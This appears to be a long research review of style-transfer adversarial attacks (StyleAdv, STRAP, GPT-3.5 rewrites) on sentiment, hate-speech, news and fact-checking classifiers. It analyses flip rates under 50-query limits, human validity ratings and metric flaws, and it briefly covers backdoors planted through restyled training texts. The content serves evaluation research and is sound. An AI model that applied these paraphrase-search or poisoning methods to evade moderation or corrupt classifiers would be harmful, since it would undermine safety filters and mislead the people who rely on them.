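*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) brought prompting into attacks on text classifiers. The attack plants restyled texts in training data as hidden triggers. Qi and colleagues had used STRAP to produce such texts, but You, Hammoudeh and Lowd asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite each text in "the style/tone of" whatever they named. They tried 14 styles, including those of lawyers, sports commentators and 1940s gangster films, without training a rewriting model for any of them.

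One comparison of STRAP and GPT-3.5 uses a review that calls a film "routine, harmless diversion and little else". STRAP's biblical version is "Routine in their way, harmless diversions and little ones;". It sounds faintly biblical, but it changes one film into several diversions and "little else" into "little ones". GPT-3.5 wrote "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance.", which imitates scripture in a well-formed sentence and clearly judges the film. When asked for a tweet, STRAP returned the review unchanged, while GPT-3.5 wrote "Total snooze. Just a mindless diversion, nothing more. #Boring".

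GPT-3.5 is clearly better at style here. Its fidelity is harder to judge, because the tweet drops "harmless" and turns indifference into contempt. The prompt may have caused these changes. For sentiment, You and colleagues specified both the new style and whether the result should be positive or negative. Their prompts for abusive language also set the label, and only the prompt for news topics asked for a style alone. Five graduate students later labelled a sample of the film reviews, and their labels matched the intended ones more often for GPT-3.5's rewrites than for those of STRAP or another paraphrasing method. This shows that GPT-3.5 could follow an instruction about sentiment, but not whether it would have preserved the sentiment without one.

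You et al. also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. Rewriting film reviews in a biblical style lowered their average perplexity by 224 with GPT-3.5 and by 119 with STRAP. For news items, where the prompt concerned only style, the reductions were 16.1 and 12.1. Natural text often has low perplexity, but Krishna et al. had rejected perplexity as a measure of fluency because clumsy sentences made of common words also have low perplexity.

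### What newer models change

Later models write far more fluently than GPT-2, but tests from 2026 still show a trade-off between matching a style and preserving meaning. In *HyperStyler*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared how well prompted models and a trained system, also called HyperStyler, could imitate individual writers from a few writing samples. HyperStyler has under 900 million parameters and, like STRAP, learns to rebuild sentences from neutral paraphrases.

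One score measures how far a rewrite has moved from the original author's style, as a share of the distance between the two authors. Another measures how much of the gap to the target author it has closed. On posts from the discussion site Reddit, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, scored 92% on the first and 12% on the second. HyperStyler scored 82% and 15%. GPT-5.4 left the original style almost completely but came only slightly closer to the target, which fits Reif and colleagues' observation that models drift towards a style of their own. It also moved further from the source than the smaller GPT-5-mini but preserved meaning less well, scoring 0.60 against 0.73.

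Human raters were also unimpressed. Shown samples of the target author's writing, they picked GPT-5.4's rewrite over the untouched original as the likelier match only 47% of the time, slightly below chance. They picked HyperStyler's rewrite 61% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 2 for shared content, the two systems scored 1.17 and 1.15, a little above "somewhat similar". The raters agreed on style only slightly more often than chance, so the 47% is a rough figure. Reddit users are also much harder to imitate than the Bible, whose style is easy to recognise from words like "thou" and "cometh", so a model that fails to imitate Reddit users may still imitate the Bible very well.

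HyperStyler's errors resemble STRAP's. When it rewrote a terse complaint about early-season sports rankings using samples from a more talkative author, it added "I'm glad someone is enjoying the game. AJ Green is a good player", although the complaint didn't mention anyone enjoying anything.

Automatic scores for style may not reflect what readers notice. *AuthorMix* (2026) compared human ratings of 250 rewrites with automatic scores and found moderate correlations for meaning (0.47) and fluency (0.41), but no significant correlation for style (0.10). The raters agreed poorly with one another about style, which limits how well any automatic score could match their ratings.

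Meaning is the more important thing to measure for adversarial examples, but the usual tools don't reliably separate changes in meaning from changes in wording. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini shifted the meaning of student essays more than human revisers did, even when instructed to make minimal edits. The evidence is the distance between numerical representations of the essays before and after revision, which can also grow when only the wording changes.

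In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) showed how badly automatic scores of content preservation can mislead. They built a test set of 500 rewrites. Some changed the style a great deal but kept the content, while others stayed close to the original wording but contained a deliberate error. For example, one source sentence reports that the president of China lunched with the Brazilian president. In the erroneous version, he enjoys lunches with "the Brazilian first lady", which changes few words but makes the sentence about a different person. Across the set, a standard similarity score based on numerical representations of the text had a correlation of 0.01 with human judgments of content preservation, and BLEU had a correlation of −0.17. On older collections of system outputs, the correlations for the same two scores had averaged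 0.62 and 0.57, probably because the bad rewrites in those collections also happened to look unlike their sources.

The similarity model that Krishna and colleagues used was not one of the eight metrics tested, but it works on a similar principle. STRAP's average of 63.5 on the eleven styles is therefore not the percentage of meaning that survived. A successful biblical rewrite might lose points for its vocabulary, while a tweet about a straw machine might still score well.

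The best judge in the test was another language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It received the source, the rewrite and the intended style, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with people's. Even such judges approve more changes of meaning when much of the surrounding wording also changes. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "often" with "always" or "roughly" with "exactly". Four recent models judged each altered passage twice, once with nothing else changed and once after Gemma 4, a Google model, had reworded everything except the altered sentence. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed and 60 of 77 after the rewording. The other three models' rates of wrong approval also rose, by 23 to 35 percentage points. In one case, DeepSeek's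 output identified the change from "often" to "always" but described it as minor and approved the passage.

Gemma had instructions to keep every factual claim and qualification, but a review of 24 of its rewrites found a further possible change of meaning in 20 of them. Some of the extra approvals were therefore for passages with more than one error. Giving the judges a short checklist of changes to look for, in certainty, frequency and scope, cut the wrong approvals to 19 of 80 for Gemma, which was also one of the judges, and to at most one for each of the others. Kaliutau did not test how many accurate paraphrases judges using the checklist would reject.

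## What a flip rate above 90% measures

Qi and colleagues report a flip rate above 90% for film reviews. StyleAdv tries up to 50 rewrites of each review, and the review counts as flipped if at least one of them fools the classifier. The percentage of individual rewrites that fool it can therefore be lower than 90%.

For a sentence *x* that the classifier correctly labels *y*, the attack runs as follows:

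1. STRAP rewrites the sentence in five styles: Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics.
2. The attacker submits the rewrites to the classifier one at a time. The attack succeeds if any rewrite *x′* gives *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.
3. If several rewrites succeed, the attacker keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. A similarity model called Sentence-BERT measures the closeness.
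4. If none succeeds, the attacker changes STRAP's random seed, which produces new rewrites in the same styles, and tries again. The attack fails if it reaches 50 queries without a flip.

The limit allows ten rounds, with one rewrite per style in each round. Step 3 ranks the successful rewrites but sets no minimum similarity. If only one rewrite in 50 changes the prediction, the attacker keeps it, however little it resembles the original.

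Qi and colleagues set a limit of fifty queries per sentence because a real service would not tolerate unlimited queries. Fifty is still generous, since an attacker might use a whole day's posts on one sentence. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, use the same limit and cite estimates that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user.

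### Results on three tasks

Qi and colleagues compared StyleAdv with two other sentence-level attacks, GAN and SCPN, under the same limit. GAN turns a sentence into a list of numbers, alters them slightly and generates a new sentence from the result. SCPN paraphrases a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure. GAN has no results for hate speech or news because the researchers could not train a usable model on those datasets.

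| Share of attacks that flipped the prediction | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: GAN | 26.4% | 39.4% | 47.5% |
| Film reviews: SCPN | 52.8% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| Film reviews: StyleAdv | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate speech: SCPN | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Hate speech: StyleAdv | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| News topics: SCPN | 33.0% | 30.9% | 51.0% |
| News topics: StyleAdv | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% |

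StyleAdv's flip rate passed 90% only on film reviews, though it beat its rivals in every test. A classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts did not predict how well it would resist the attack. On news topics, BERT and DistilBERT were within 0.1 percentage points of each other in accuracy on unaltered texts, but StyleAdv flipped DistilBERT's predictions about 1.5 times as often as BERT's.

The StyleAdv rewrites were also more fluent by automatic measures. For rewritten film reviews that fooled BERT, the average perplexity was 229 with StyleAdv, 553 with SCPN and 4,644 with GAN. A grammar checker found 1.15 errors per rewrite for StyleAdv and more than three for each of the others. In attacks on BERT using hate speech data, SCPN had a lower perplexity than StyleAdv, 223 to 263. This is the one exception in the results to Qi and colleagues' claim that StyleAdv was better on every measure.

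The perplexity scores probably overstate how fluent StyleAdv's output is. Qi and colleagues computed them with GPT-2, and STRAP consists of GPT-2 models. A language model tends to assign high probability to text from similar models, whether or not people find it natural. The grammar checker is unrelated to STRAP, so its results are better evidence.

Qi and colleagues guess that both attacks are less effective on hate speech because abusive words largely determine the classifiers' decisions and paraphrasing seldom replaces those words. They suggest that all paraphrasing attacks could have this weakness, and leave the question to later research.

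The guess is plausible for hateful sentences, but most of the attacked sentences were probably clean. If the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, at most about 12.5% of the sentences that BERT labels correctly are hateful. Even if StyleAdv flipped all of them, about 39 of its 51 percentage points would have to come from clean sentences that BERT labelled hateful after rewriting. A paraphrase is unlikely to add a slur, so something other than abusive words must have caused many of those flips.

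### What fifty tries do to a success rate

Suppose every rewrite has the same probability *p* of flipping the classifier, independently of the others. All 50 rewrites fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, so the attack succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

If an attacker tries 50 rewrites of each review, and each rewrite independently has probability *p* of changing the prediction, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. For BERT on film reviews, the flip rate is 91.5%, so (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ is 0.085 and *p* is about 0.048. An attacker could therefore reach this flip rate even if fewer than one rewrite in 20 changed the prediction.

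The table applies the same calculation to every result for StyleAdv and compares it with the classifier's error rate on unaltered test texts.

| | Error on ordinary texts | StyleAdv flip rate | Flip rate per query that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 8.3% | 91.5% | 4.8% |
| Film reviews, ALBERT | 11.9% | 95.5% | 6.0% |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 9.9% | 96.2% | 6.3% |
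| Hate speech, BERT | 7.7% | 51.3% | 1.4% |
| Hate speech, ALBERT | 9.5% | 59.0% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech, DistilBERT | 7.5% | 31.0% | 0.7% |
| News topics, BERT | 8.8% | 58.4% | 1.7% |
| News topics, ALBERT | 9.0% | 80.7% | 3.2% |
| News topics, DistilBERT | 8.7% | 89.5% | 4.4% |

In every row, the rate in the last column is lower than the classifier's ordinary error rate. If BERT misjudged rewritten reviews at random as often as it misjudges ordinary ones, 50 tries per review would flip 98.7% of the reviews. This comparison slightly understates the attack's effectiveness, because StyleAdv starts only from sentences the classifier gets right, and a faithful rewrite of such a sentence should cause fewer errors than a new sentence.

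The last column also assumes that all sentences are equally easy to flip, which is surely false. If they differ, the average flip rate per query has to be higher to give the same result. Suppose 80% of reviews flip on one rewrite in five, and the other 20% on about one in 59. The attack then succeeds on nearly all of the easy reviews and 57% of the hard ones, or 91.5% overall, but the average flip rate per query is 16.3%, more than three times as high as before.

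When a sentence is already easy to flip, raising *p*, the chance that a single rewrite succeeds, adds little to the success rate. Going from 5% to 10% increases the chance of success within 50 tries only from 92.3% to 99.5%, while going from 5% to zero removes it altogether. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average success rate over unequal sentences is never higher than the success rate at their average *p*. For BERT on film reviews, the average *p* must therefore be at least 4.8%. It could be as high as 91.5%, if 91.5% of reviews flipped on every rewrite and the rest never did.

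Differences between styles, by contrast, slightly lower the average flip rate needed to reach the published figure. If each style gets ten tries and only one of the five ever flips a prediction, that style must flip 21.8% of the time, or 4.4% averaged over all queries. The published figure is therefore compatible with a flip rate per query from about 4% to over 90%.

When a system gets many attempts, the chance of success per attempt often differs widely between items. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines language models' repeated attempts at maths problems and repeated attempts to make AI systems comply with harmful requests. For any single problem or prompt, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across all problems or prompts usually fell much more slowly, because a minority had very low success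 rates per attempt. If film reviews are similar, most of the 8.5% that StyleAdv failed to flip against BERT would probably not flip after another 50 tries.

Both kinds of rate are easy to report. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, a benchmark of attacks on models that choose between fixed options, define them side by side. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the *j*th altered version of text *i* causes an error and 0 otherwise, and let *K*ᵢ be the number of altered versions of text *i*. For a set *D* of texts that the model gets right:

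- sample-level success rate = Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ / |*D*|
- candidate-level success rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *K*ᵢ

The first formula takes a maximum, so a text counts the same whether one of its versions succeeds or all of them do. StyleAdv's flip rates are sample-level, and Qi and colleagues report no candidate-level figures.

A flip rate can be much higher when the attacker picks the best of several rewrites for each text than when every rewrite counts separately. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite factual claims using 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, vague wording and appeals to popularity. These techniques change the rhetoric more than the register, but the choice of how to count successes is the same. The classifier, a version of RoBERTa, received each claim together with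 the correct evidence from Wikipedia. On average, a rewrite made it accept 7.0% of the false claims that it had previously rejected. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of the 15 rewrites for each claim, it accepted 75.9%.

If each of 15 independent attempts has a 7.0% chance of success, at least one should succeed 66% of the time. The actual rate was higher, probably because some techniques worked much better than others. Vague wording alone succeeded 38% of the time. On a second dataset, with longer claims and more evidence, the average success rate was 3.9%, and at least one of the 15 attempts succeeded 43.4% of the time, compared with a predicted 45%.

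With repeated tries, an attack can also succeed because the rewriting system made a mistake. If one rewrite in 20 reversed a review's sentiment, a perfect classifier would correctly change its answer each time, and a 50-query attack would record a success on 92% of reviews. Something like this evidently happened with StyleAdv, since human raters found that only 49.5% of its successful rewrites had kept the original sentiment.

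Lan and colleagues altered film reviews with typing errors, word swaps and sentence-level edits, searching for versions that would fool a model called Jev. They found at least one such version for 93.9% of the reviews. The rate fell to 73.5% when they counted only versions that two other language models still gave the original label. They then tested the same versions on five other models, without searching for new ones. The rates were 65% to 78% before the label check and 17% to 39% after it.

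### The tweet that flipped

The attack scores 100% on the "hell houses" review, although only one of the five rewrites, the plain "tweet", flipped the classifier. The most heavily styled rewrite, the biblical one, failed, even though it recommends the film "to them that are unlearned in the works of the pentacostal practices". If an unusual style caused the misclassification, the biblical version should have been more likely to flip the classifier than the tweet.

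STRAP's tweets are often this plain, as their low style accuracy suggested. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from restyled ones, testing each style separately. BERT was right 94.7% of the time for the Bible style and about 93% for poetry, Shakespeare and lyrics, but only 78.4% for tweets.

One example can't establish which styles cause the most flips, and the published success rates combine all five styles. Separating the rates by style would be simple, because every successful rewrite has a known target style. If biblical rewrites flipped BERT far more often per query than tweet-style rewrites did, there would be stronger evidence that style causes the flips.

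### The missing comparison with plain paraphrases

Every StyleAdv rewrite changes the wording as well as the style. Measuring how much the style contributes to the flip rate would require running the same attack with 50 paraphrases per sentence that have no target style, and using the same rule to choose among the successful ones. Qi and colleagues did not run this comparison.

STRAP's first step is already a plain paraphraser, so it could supply the 50 paraphrases. But a restyled sentence also goes through a second model, where it could lose more meaning. A stricter control would train a second model on film reviews as a sixth style. Sentences would then go through both steps and come out in the style the classifier was trained on. Since 50 tries might push both flip rates close to 100%, the comparison should also include the flip rate per query.

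The closest thing to a control in the original experiment is SCPN, which changes a sentence's grammar without aiming at a style. It flipped BERT on 52.8% of film reviews, so more than half were vulnerable without any change of register. StyleAdv did much better, but SCPN is an older and clumsier paraphraser, and it may have had fewer tries. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (Kassem and Saad, 2024), which later ran both attacks, describes SCPN as using ten grammatical templates. Qi and colleagues state the 50-query limit but not how many queries each attack used. If SCPN made only ten tries per review and StyleAdv made 50, their flip rates per try were 7.2% and 4.8%.

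Lan and colleagues show that such controls are practical. Their benchmark includes plain paraphrases and repeat runs on unaltered texts, which catch answers that change without any edit. After the label check, the attacks taken together did better against Jev than plain paraphrases in all 16 groups of tasks. But those attacks don't target a register, so the result is not evidence about style.

### Attacks on newer classifiers

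Kassem and Saad come closest to repeating the StyleAdv experiment. For each text, they generated ten rewrites in each of the five styles, submitted all 50 to the classifier, and kept the successful one most similar to the original. Their tasks were film-review sentiment with two grades and with five, news topics, hate speech, and offensive tweets. They tested two sizes of BERT, two of its 2019 successor RoBERTa, and DeBERTa-v3, released in 2021.

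They also tested two paraphrasers that have no target style. The first is FLAN-T5, a Google language model that they trained on pairs of paraphrases. The second is the same model after further training by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score. Half of the score was for lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and half was for producing a paraphrase that implied the original sentence and followed from it.

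| Accuracy on the altered texts | StyleAdv | Plain paraphraser | Paraphraser trained to fool the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.6% | 64.4% | 34.8% |
| BERT-large | 30.0% | 64.9% | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 29.3% | 67.5% | 37.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 28.0% | 89.8% | 40.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 36.8% | 63.4% | 34.7% |

StyleAdv still works on these newer classifiers. The accuracies don't convert directly into flip rates, because they can include texts that a classifier got wrong before the attack, and ordinary accuracy on the five-grade sentiment task was just 54% to 58%. Human raters accepted only 32.2% of 31 sampled StyleAdv rewrites as valid, compared with 72% of 36 from the specially trained paraphraser.

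The plain paraphraser did much less damage than StyleAdv, but the gap may come from the number of tries rather than from style, since Kassem and Saad report no 50-try search for the plain paraphraser. Results for the specially trained paraphraser support this explanation. It has no target style either, yet it did nearly as much damage as StyleAdv to four of the classifiers and slightly more to DeBERTa-v3. It isn't a matched control, because it learned from the classifier's responses over 30 rounds of training, but it shows that paraphrases can do most of StyleAdv's damage without a change of register if they are selected for their effect on the classifier.

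Leite and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write one neutral paraphrase and one informal version of each claim, with no search. They tested three classifiers trained for fact-checking (RoBERTa, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) on two datasets, with and without evidence, which gave 12 comparisons. Informal rewriting lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points and neutral paraphrasing by 2.5. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more in eight of the 12 comparisons, and the gap between the two effects was always less than two points.

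Those results don't show whether register helps an attacker who can try many times. Przybyła and colleagues come closer to answering this. They gave the language model OLMo 7B different instructions for rewriting the same texts, always with a limit of 50 queries. They attacked four classifiers: BERT, an older type of neural network called a BiLSTM, and two sizes of Google's Gemma. The tasks were to detect propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan (strongly one-sided) news.

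The score multiplies three numbers for each text: whether the prediction flipped (0 or 1), the similarity in meaning, and the similarity in spelling. The table gives averages over the four classifiers, on 400 texts per task.

| Instruction | Propaganda | False claims | Rumours | Hyperpartisan news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | 0.242 | 0.304 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| Paraphrase | 0.236 | 0.303 | 0.122 | 0.147 |
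| More formal | 0.240 | 0.294 | 0.149 | 0.153 |
| Less formal | 0.263 | 0.324 | 0.130 | 0.178 |

The best instruction always moved a text away from its own register. Journalism and encyclopaedia text worked best when made less formal, and social media posts when made more formal. These instructions scored 7% to 21% higher than the better plain instruction. Strengthening a text's existing register mostly brought no gain. This is the best evidence in these experiments that changing register has an effect beyond that of rewording, though the effect is far smaller than one might infer from a flip rate above 90%.

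The attack breaks each rewrite into small edits, such as replacing "is resulting in" with "has caused", and adds them to the original until the prediction flips. A successful result may therefore contain only one informal phrase in an otherwise formal article. An instruction to change register might also help the attack just by giving it more edits to choose from.

A simpler version of the attack, closer to StyleAdv, submits the rewritten passages whole. Przybyła and colleagues used the informal instruction for three of the tasks and the formal one for rumours. Within 50 queries, the attack changed BERT's answer on 56% of the propaganda texts, 64% of the factual claims, 17% of the rumours and 30% of the news articles. The rumour threads and news articles are hundreds of words long, so rewriting a passage leaves most of the text untouched. Results for the other three classifiers were broadly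 similar, and the Gemma models were not necessarily harder to fool than BERT.

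## Validity and what human raters found

Only a human reader can tell whether a flip was a mistake, so Qi and colleagues had people check this for one of their three tasks, film reviews. They drew 200 successful rewrites at random from each attack. For each rewrite, three people from a data annotation company independently judged whether it had the same sentiment as the original, and the majority answer was used. The last column of the table multiplies the resulting validity by each attack's flip rate.

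| Attack on film reviews | Validity | Flip rate against BERT | Flip rate × validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAdv | 49.5% | 91.5% | 45.3% |
| SCPN | 43% | 52.8% | 22.7% |
| GAN | 3% | 26.4% | 0.8% |

StyleAdv has the highest validity, but it leads SCPN by only 13 rewrites in 200. Even if the two attacks kept the sentiment equally often, samples of this size would differ by that much about one time in five.

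GAN's 3% is odd because annotators guessing between SST-2's two labels would have matched the original sentiment about half the time, even on gibberish. Either GAN reversed the sentiment of nearly every review or, more likely given its very high perplexity, the annotators answered "no" whenever they could find no sentiment. A "no" can therefore mean that the rewrite reversed the sentiment, lost it or made no sense, but the classifier is right to change its answer only when the sentiment has reversed.

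The GAN result suggests that Qi et al.'s annotators were not simply guessing. Guessing would explain StyleAdv's score of 49.5%, but it would also have put GAN near 50%. Careless rating is a real risk with these sentences. You et al. first hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but switched to graduate students after finding that the workers barely beat chance even on unaltered SST-2 reviews.

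The annotators did not rate any unaltered reviews, so the study has no baseline. In other studies, people disagreed with some of the dataset's labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 88.8% agreement on original reviews, and You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, found 93%, or 13 of 14 sentences. StyleAdv's 49.5% should therefore be compared with about 90%, not 100%. Qi and colleagues do not report how often the annotators disagreed with each other, or which of the three classifiers the rated rewrites had fooled.

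### The tasks nobody rated

Qi and colleagues had human raters judge only the rewrites of film reviews, citing cost. The validity of StyleAdv's rewrites of hate speech and news is therefore unknown, and the ratings for film reviews are a poor guide to either.

Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge three word-level attacks on several tasks. The workers saw 100 altered sentences per attack and said whether each belonged to the same category as the original, scoring 1 for yes, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for no.

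| Average label match | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| CLARE | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| R&R | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Every attack did well on news, as expected if rewording usually preserves the topic. The scores and the ranking of the attacks both changed between film reviews and hate speech. TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, was the best of the three on film reviews but by far the worst on hate speech, while CLARE, which uses a language model to propose the new words, went from worst to best. These attacks change a few words, whereas StyleAdv rewrites whole sentences, so their scores can't be applied directly to StyleAdv. The differences between tasks still make it risky to apply the 49.5% to StyleAdv's other flip rates, and the correction for news may well be much smaller.

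Qi and colleagues say their examples are about as valid as those in earlier work, and call low validity a common, unsolved problem. Reported validity is higher for some other attacks. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, reports that Mechanical Turk workers found the label preserved in 67.6% of sampled texts, and in 61% to 74% depending on the attack method. But *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) cautions against comparing rates between papers, because they depend on the instructions, the raters' strictness and the dataset. The comparison of StyleAdv with SCPN and GAN is safer, since the same procedure produced all three figures.

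### Discounting the success rate

A reasonable estimate is that StyleAdv, run as published against BERT, produces a film review that BERT misclassifies but people still read correctly about 45% of the time (91.5% × 49.5%). Sampling error alone gives a range of 39% to 52%.

An attacker could do better than 45%. StyleAdv keeps one successful rewrite per review, whether or not it is valid. A person posting reviews can read the rewrites, discard those that no longer make the original point, and keep trying. Suppose one rewrite in five flips the classifier's label for a review, and half of those flips are valid. StyleAdv ends with a valid rewrite about half the time. An attacker who rejects invalid rewrites has a 10% chance of success on each try, or 99.5% within 50 tries.

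An attacker could also do worse than the 45%. A service might block the account long before the fiftieth query. A rewrite that keeps a review's sentiment may lose everything else the writer wanted to say, as when STRAP turned "a stunning lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord". It may also read so strangely that a moderator removes it. The 45% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the threat.

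### Why half the flips can be invalid when few rewrites are

Despite the 49.5% figure, STRAP could be changing the sentiment of far fewer than half of the texts it rewrites. The annotators saw only rewrites that had changed the classifier's answer. A good classifier changes its answer whenever the sentiment changes, so this sample would overrepresent rewrites that changed the sentiment.

Suppose that STRAP rewrites each review once and reverses the sentiment in a share *r* of cases. Suppose also that the classifier misjudges a share *e* of all texts, restyled or not. There are two ways to get a flip:

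- The rewrite keeps the sentiment and the classifier gets it wrong. This happens in (1 − *r*)*e* of cases, and the flip is valid.
- The rewrite reverses the sentiment and the classifier gets it right. This happens in *r*(1 − *e*) of cases, and the flip is invalid.

The share of flips that are valid is then

validity = (1 − *r*)*e* / [(1 − *r*)*e* + *r*(1 − *e*)].

This equals one half when *r* = *e*. BERT's error rate on ordinary film reviews is 8.3%, so validity would be 49.5% if only about 8.5% of rewrites reversed the sentiment. In 1,000 rewrites, BERT would correctly change its answer on 78 of the 85 reversals and misjudge 76 of the 915 faithful rewrites. About half of these 154 flips would be invalid, even though STRAP had kept the sentiment in more than 90% of rewrites and BERT was not especially vulnerable to changes in style.

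| Rewrites that reverse the sentiment | Rewrites that flip BERT | Flips that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.0% | 82% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 63% |
| 8.5% | 15.4% | 49% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 45% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 27% |

Validity falls as the classifier becomes more accurate. With an error rate of 1% and the same 8.5% of reversals, only about 10% of flips would be valid, because the classifier would make few mistakes and would correctly label nearly all of STRAP's reversals. Low validity can therefore reflect either a good classifier or a bad rewriting system.

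Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) make the same point with examples in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. They took film reviews that STRAP had rewritten as romantic poetry, used an automatic method to pick out those whose labels looked wrong, and read them. In some, the rewriting had changed the sentiment, so the classifier's answer was correct even though it counted as a successful attack.

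The calculation rests on assumptions that StyleAdv does not meet exactly. One is that each review gets a single rewrite, whereas StyleAdv allows 50 tries. The extra tries probably lower validity, because some reviews are so plain that a classifier labels them correctly in any wording. For these reviews, the label flips only when STRAP changes the meaning by mistake, which will usually happen at least once in 50 tries. If all reviews were equally easy to flip, extra tries would not affect validity, because the first flip would be a random pick from all possible flips. StyleAdv also keeps the closest match when several rewrites succeed, which tends to raise validity.

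The formula also counts every failure as a reversal of sentiment. When a rewrite has no sentiment at all, the classifier still outputs a label, which may be the original one. If that happened half the time, validity would fall to 49.5% only if about 14.5% of rewrites lost their sentiment.

The equal error rate is the most important assumption, because the question in dispute is whether classifiers make more mistakes on restyled text. For a given *r*, extra mistakes on faithful rewrites would raise validity, so an independent estimate of *r* would provide information about the classifier.

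### Rewrites that no classifier selected

In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) estimated how often rewrites keep their label when they aren't selected for fooling a classifier. They used STRAP to rewrite SST-2 reviews in biblical style and asked people whether the original label still fitted. It did in 80% of cases, compared with 49.5% for StyleAdv's successful attacks. They also used SCPN to force sentences into one rare grammatical pattern, and 62% kept their label, compared with 43% in the attack that Qi and colleagues ran. The raters differed between the studies, and StyleAdv uses four styles besides the Bible, but selecting only the rewrites that fool a classifier would produce a drop in both cases.

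If we take the 80% at face value, *r* is 20%. At BERT's usual error rate, validity would then be only 27%. To reach 49.5%, BERT would have to misjudge about 20% of the restyled reviews that kept their sentiment, more than double its usual rate. That would be a real weakness, but a much milder one than a 91.5% flip rate suggests.

But 20% is probably too high. People reject about 10% of labels even on unaltered reviews, so part of the 20% is likely to be ordinary disagreement. If the true share of reversals is 10%, a BERT with no special weakness would give a validity of 45%, which is within sampling error of the observed figure.

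Another result from Gupta and colleagues supports the lower estimate. They gave BERT one biblical rewrite of each negative review, with no search, and BERT classified 17.0% of the rewrites as positive. They had also planted biblical reviews labelled positive in 1% of its training data, which should have raised the figure if it had any effect. With an ordinary error rate, the formula predicts 25% if *r* is 20% and 16.6% if *r* is 10%. In a study by You and colleagues, the same attack on RoBERTa, again with 1% of the training data altered, produced a figure of 19.1%.

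These figures can't establish BERT's error rate on faithful restyled reviews, because they come from different raters and cover only one style, and the formula is crude. They are consistent with anything from no increase in errors to a doubling.

Krishna and colleagues collected paraphrase ratings for rewrites that had not been selected using a classifier. A rewrite passed if at least two of its three raters called it a paraphrase, even if it was ungrammatical. STRAP's pass rate fell when it sampled words more randomly.

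| Rewrites accepted as paraphrases | Formality | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| STRAP, always taking the likeliest word | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| STRAP, sampling freely (*p* = 0.9) | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| DLSM | 24.0% | 37.3% |
| UNMT | 22.7% | 20.7% |

The second row may be closer to StyleAdv's conditions than the first, because StyleAdv needs many different rewrites of each review. Qi and colleagues do not state how freely they let STRAP sample.

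Even the score in the second row is higher than StyleAdv's 49.5%, although keeping the whole meaning is harder than keeping only the sentiment. If raters were asked only about sentiment, unselected STRAP output should score well above 54%, as it did when Gupta and colleagues asked about labels.

The same pattern appears when an attacker trains the rewriting model with a reward for fooling the classifier, instead of filtering its output. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* describes a paraphraser tested on sentences from financial news. Before this training, the paraphraser kept the label in every case that people rated, but it rarely fooled the classifier. Afterward, it fooled the classifier far more often and kept the label in 59% of cases. The most successful rival attack kept it in 50%.

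### Sounding human and keeping the label

Validity is easy to confuse with naturalness, which is how much a text reads like something a person wrote. As a rewrite of a hostile review, "A warm and generous film" is natural but invalid, while "Film bad, me hate" is valid but unnatural. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured both properties for word-level attacks. Changing more words in a review made people more likely to suspect that a computer was involved, but it had no measurable effect on whether they gave the right label. Overall, they suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals.

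Morris and colleagues had proposed testing whether altered texts look suspicious by mixing them with real ones and asking judges to tell them apart. Qi and colleagues ran such a test on their other attack, which plants restyled reviews in a classifier's training data. For each of three planting methods, annotators saw 40 altered reviews mixed with 160 normal ones and judged whether each was written by a human or distorted by a machine. Three people judged each review, and the majority vote determined its label.

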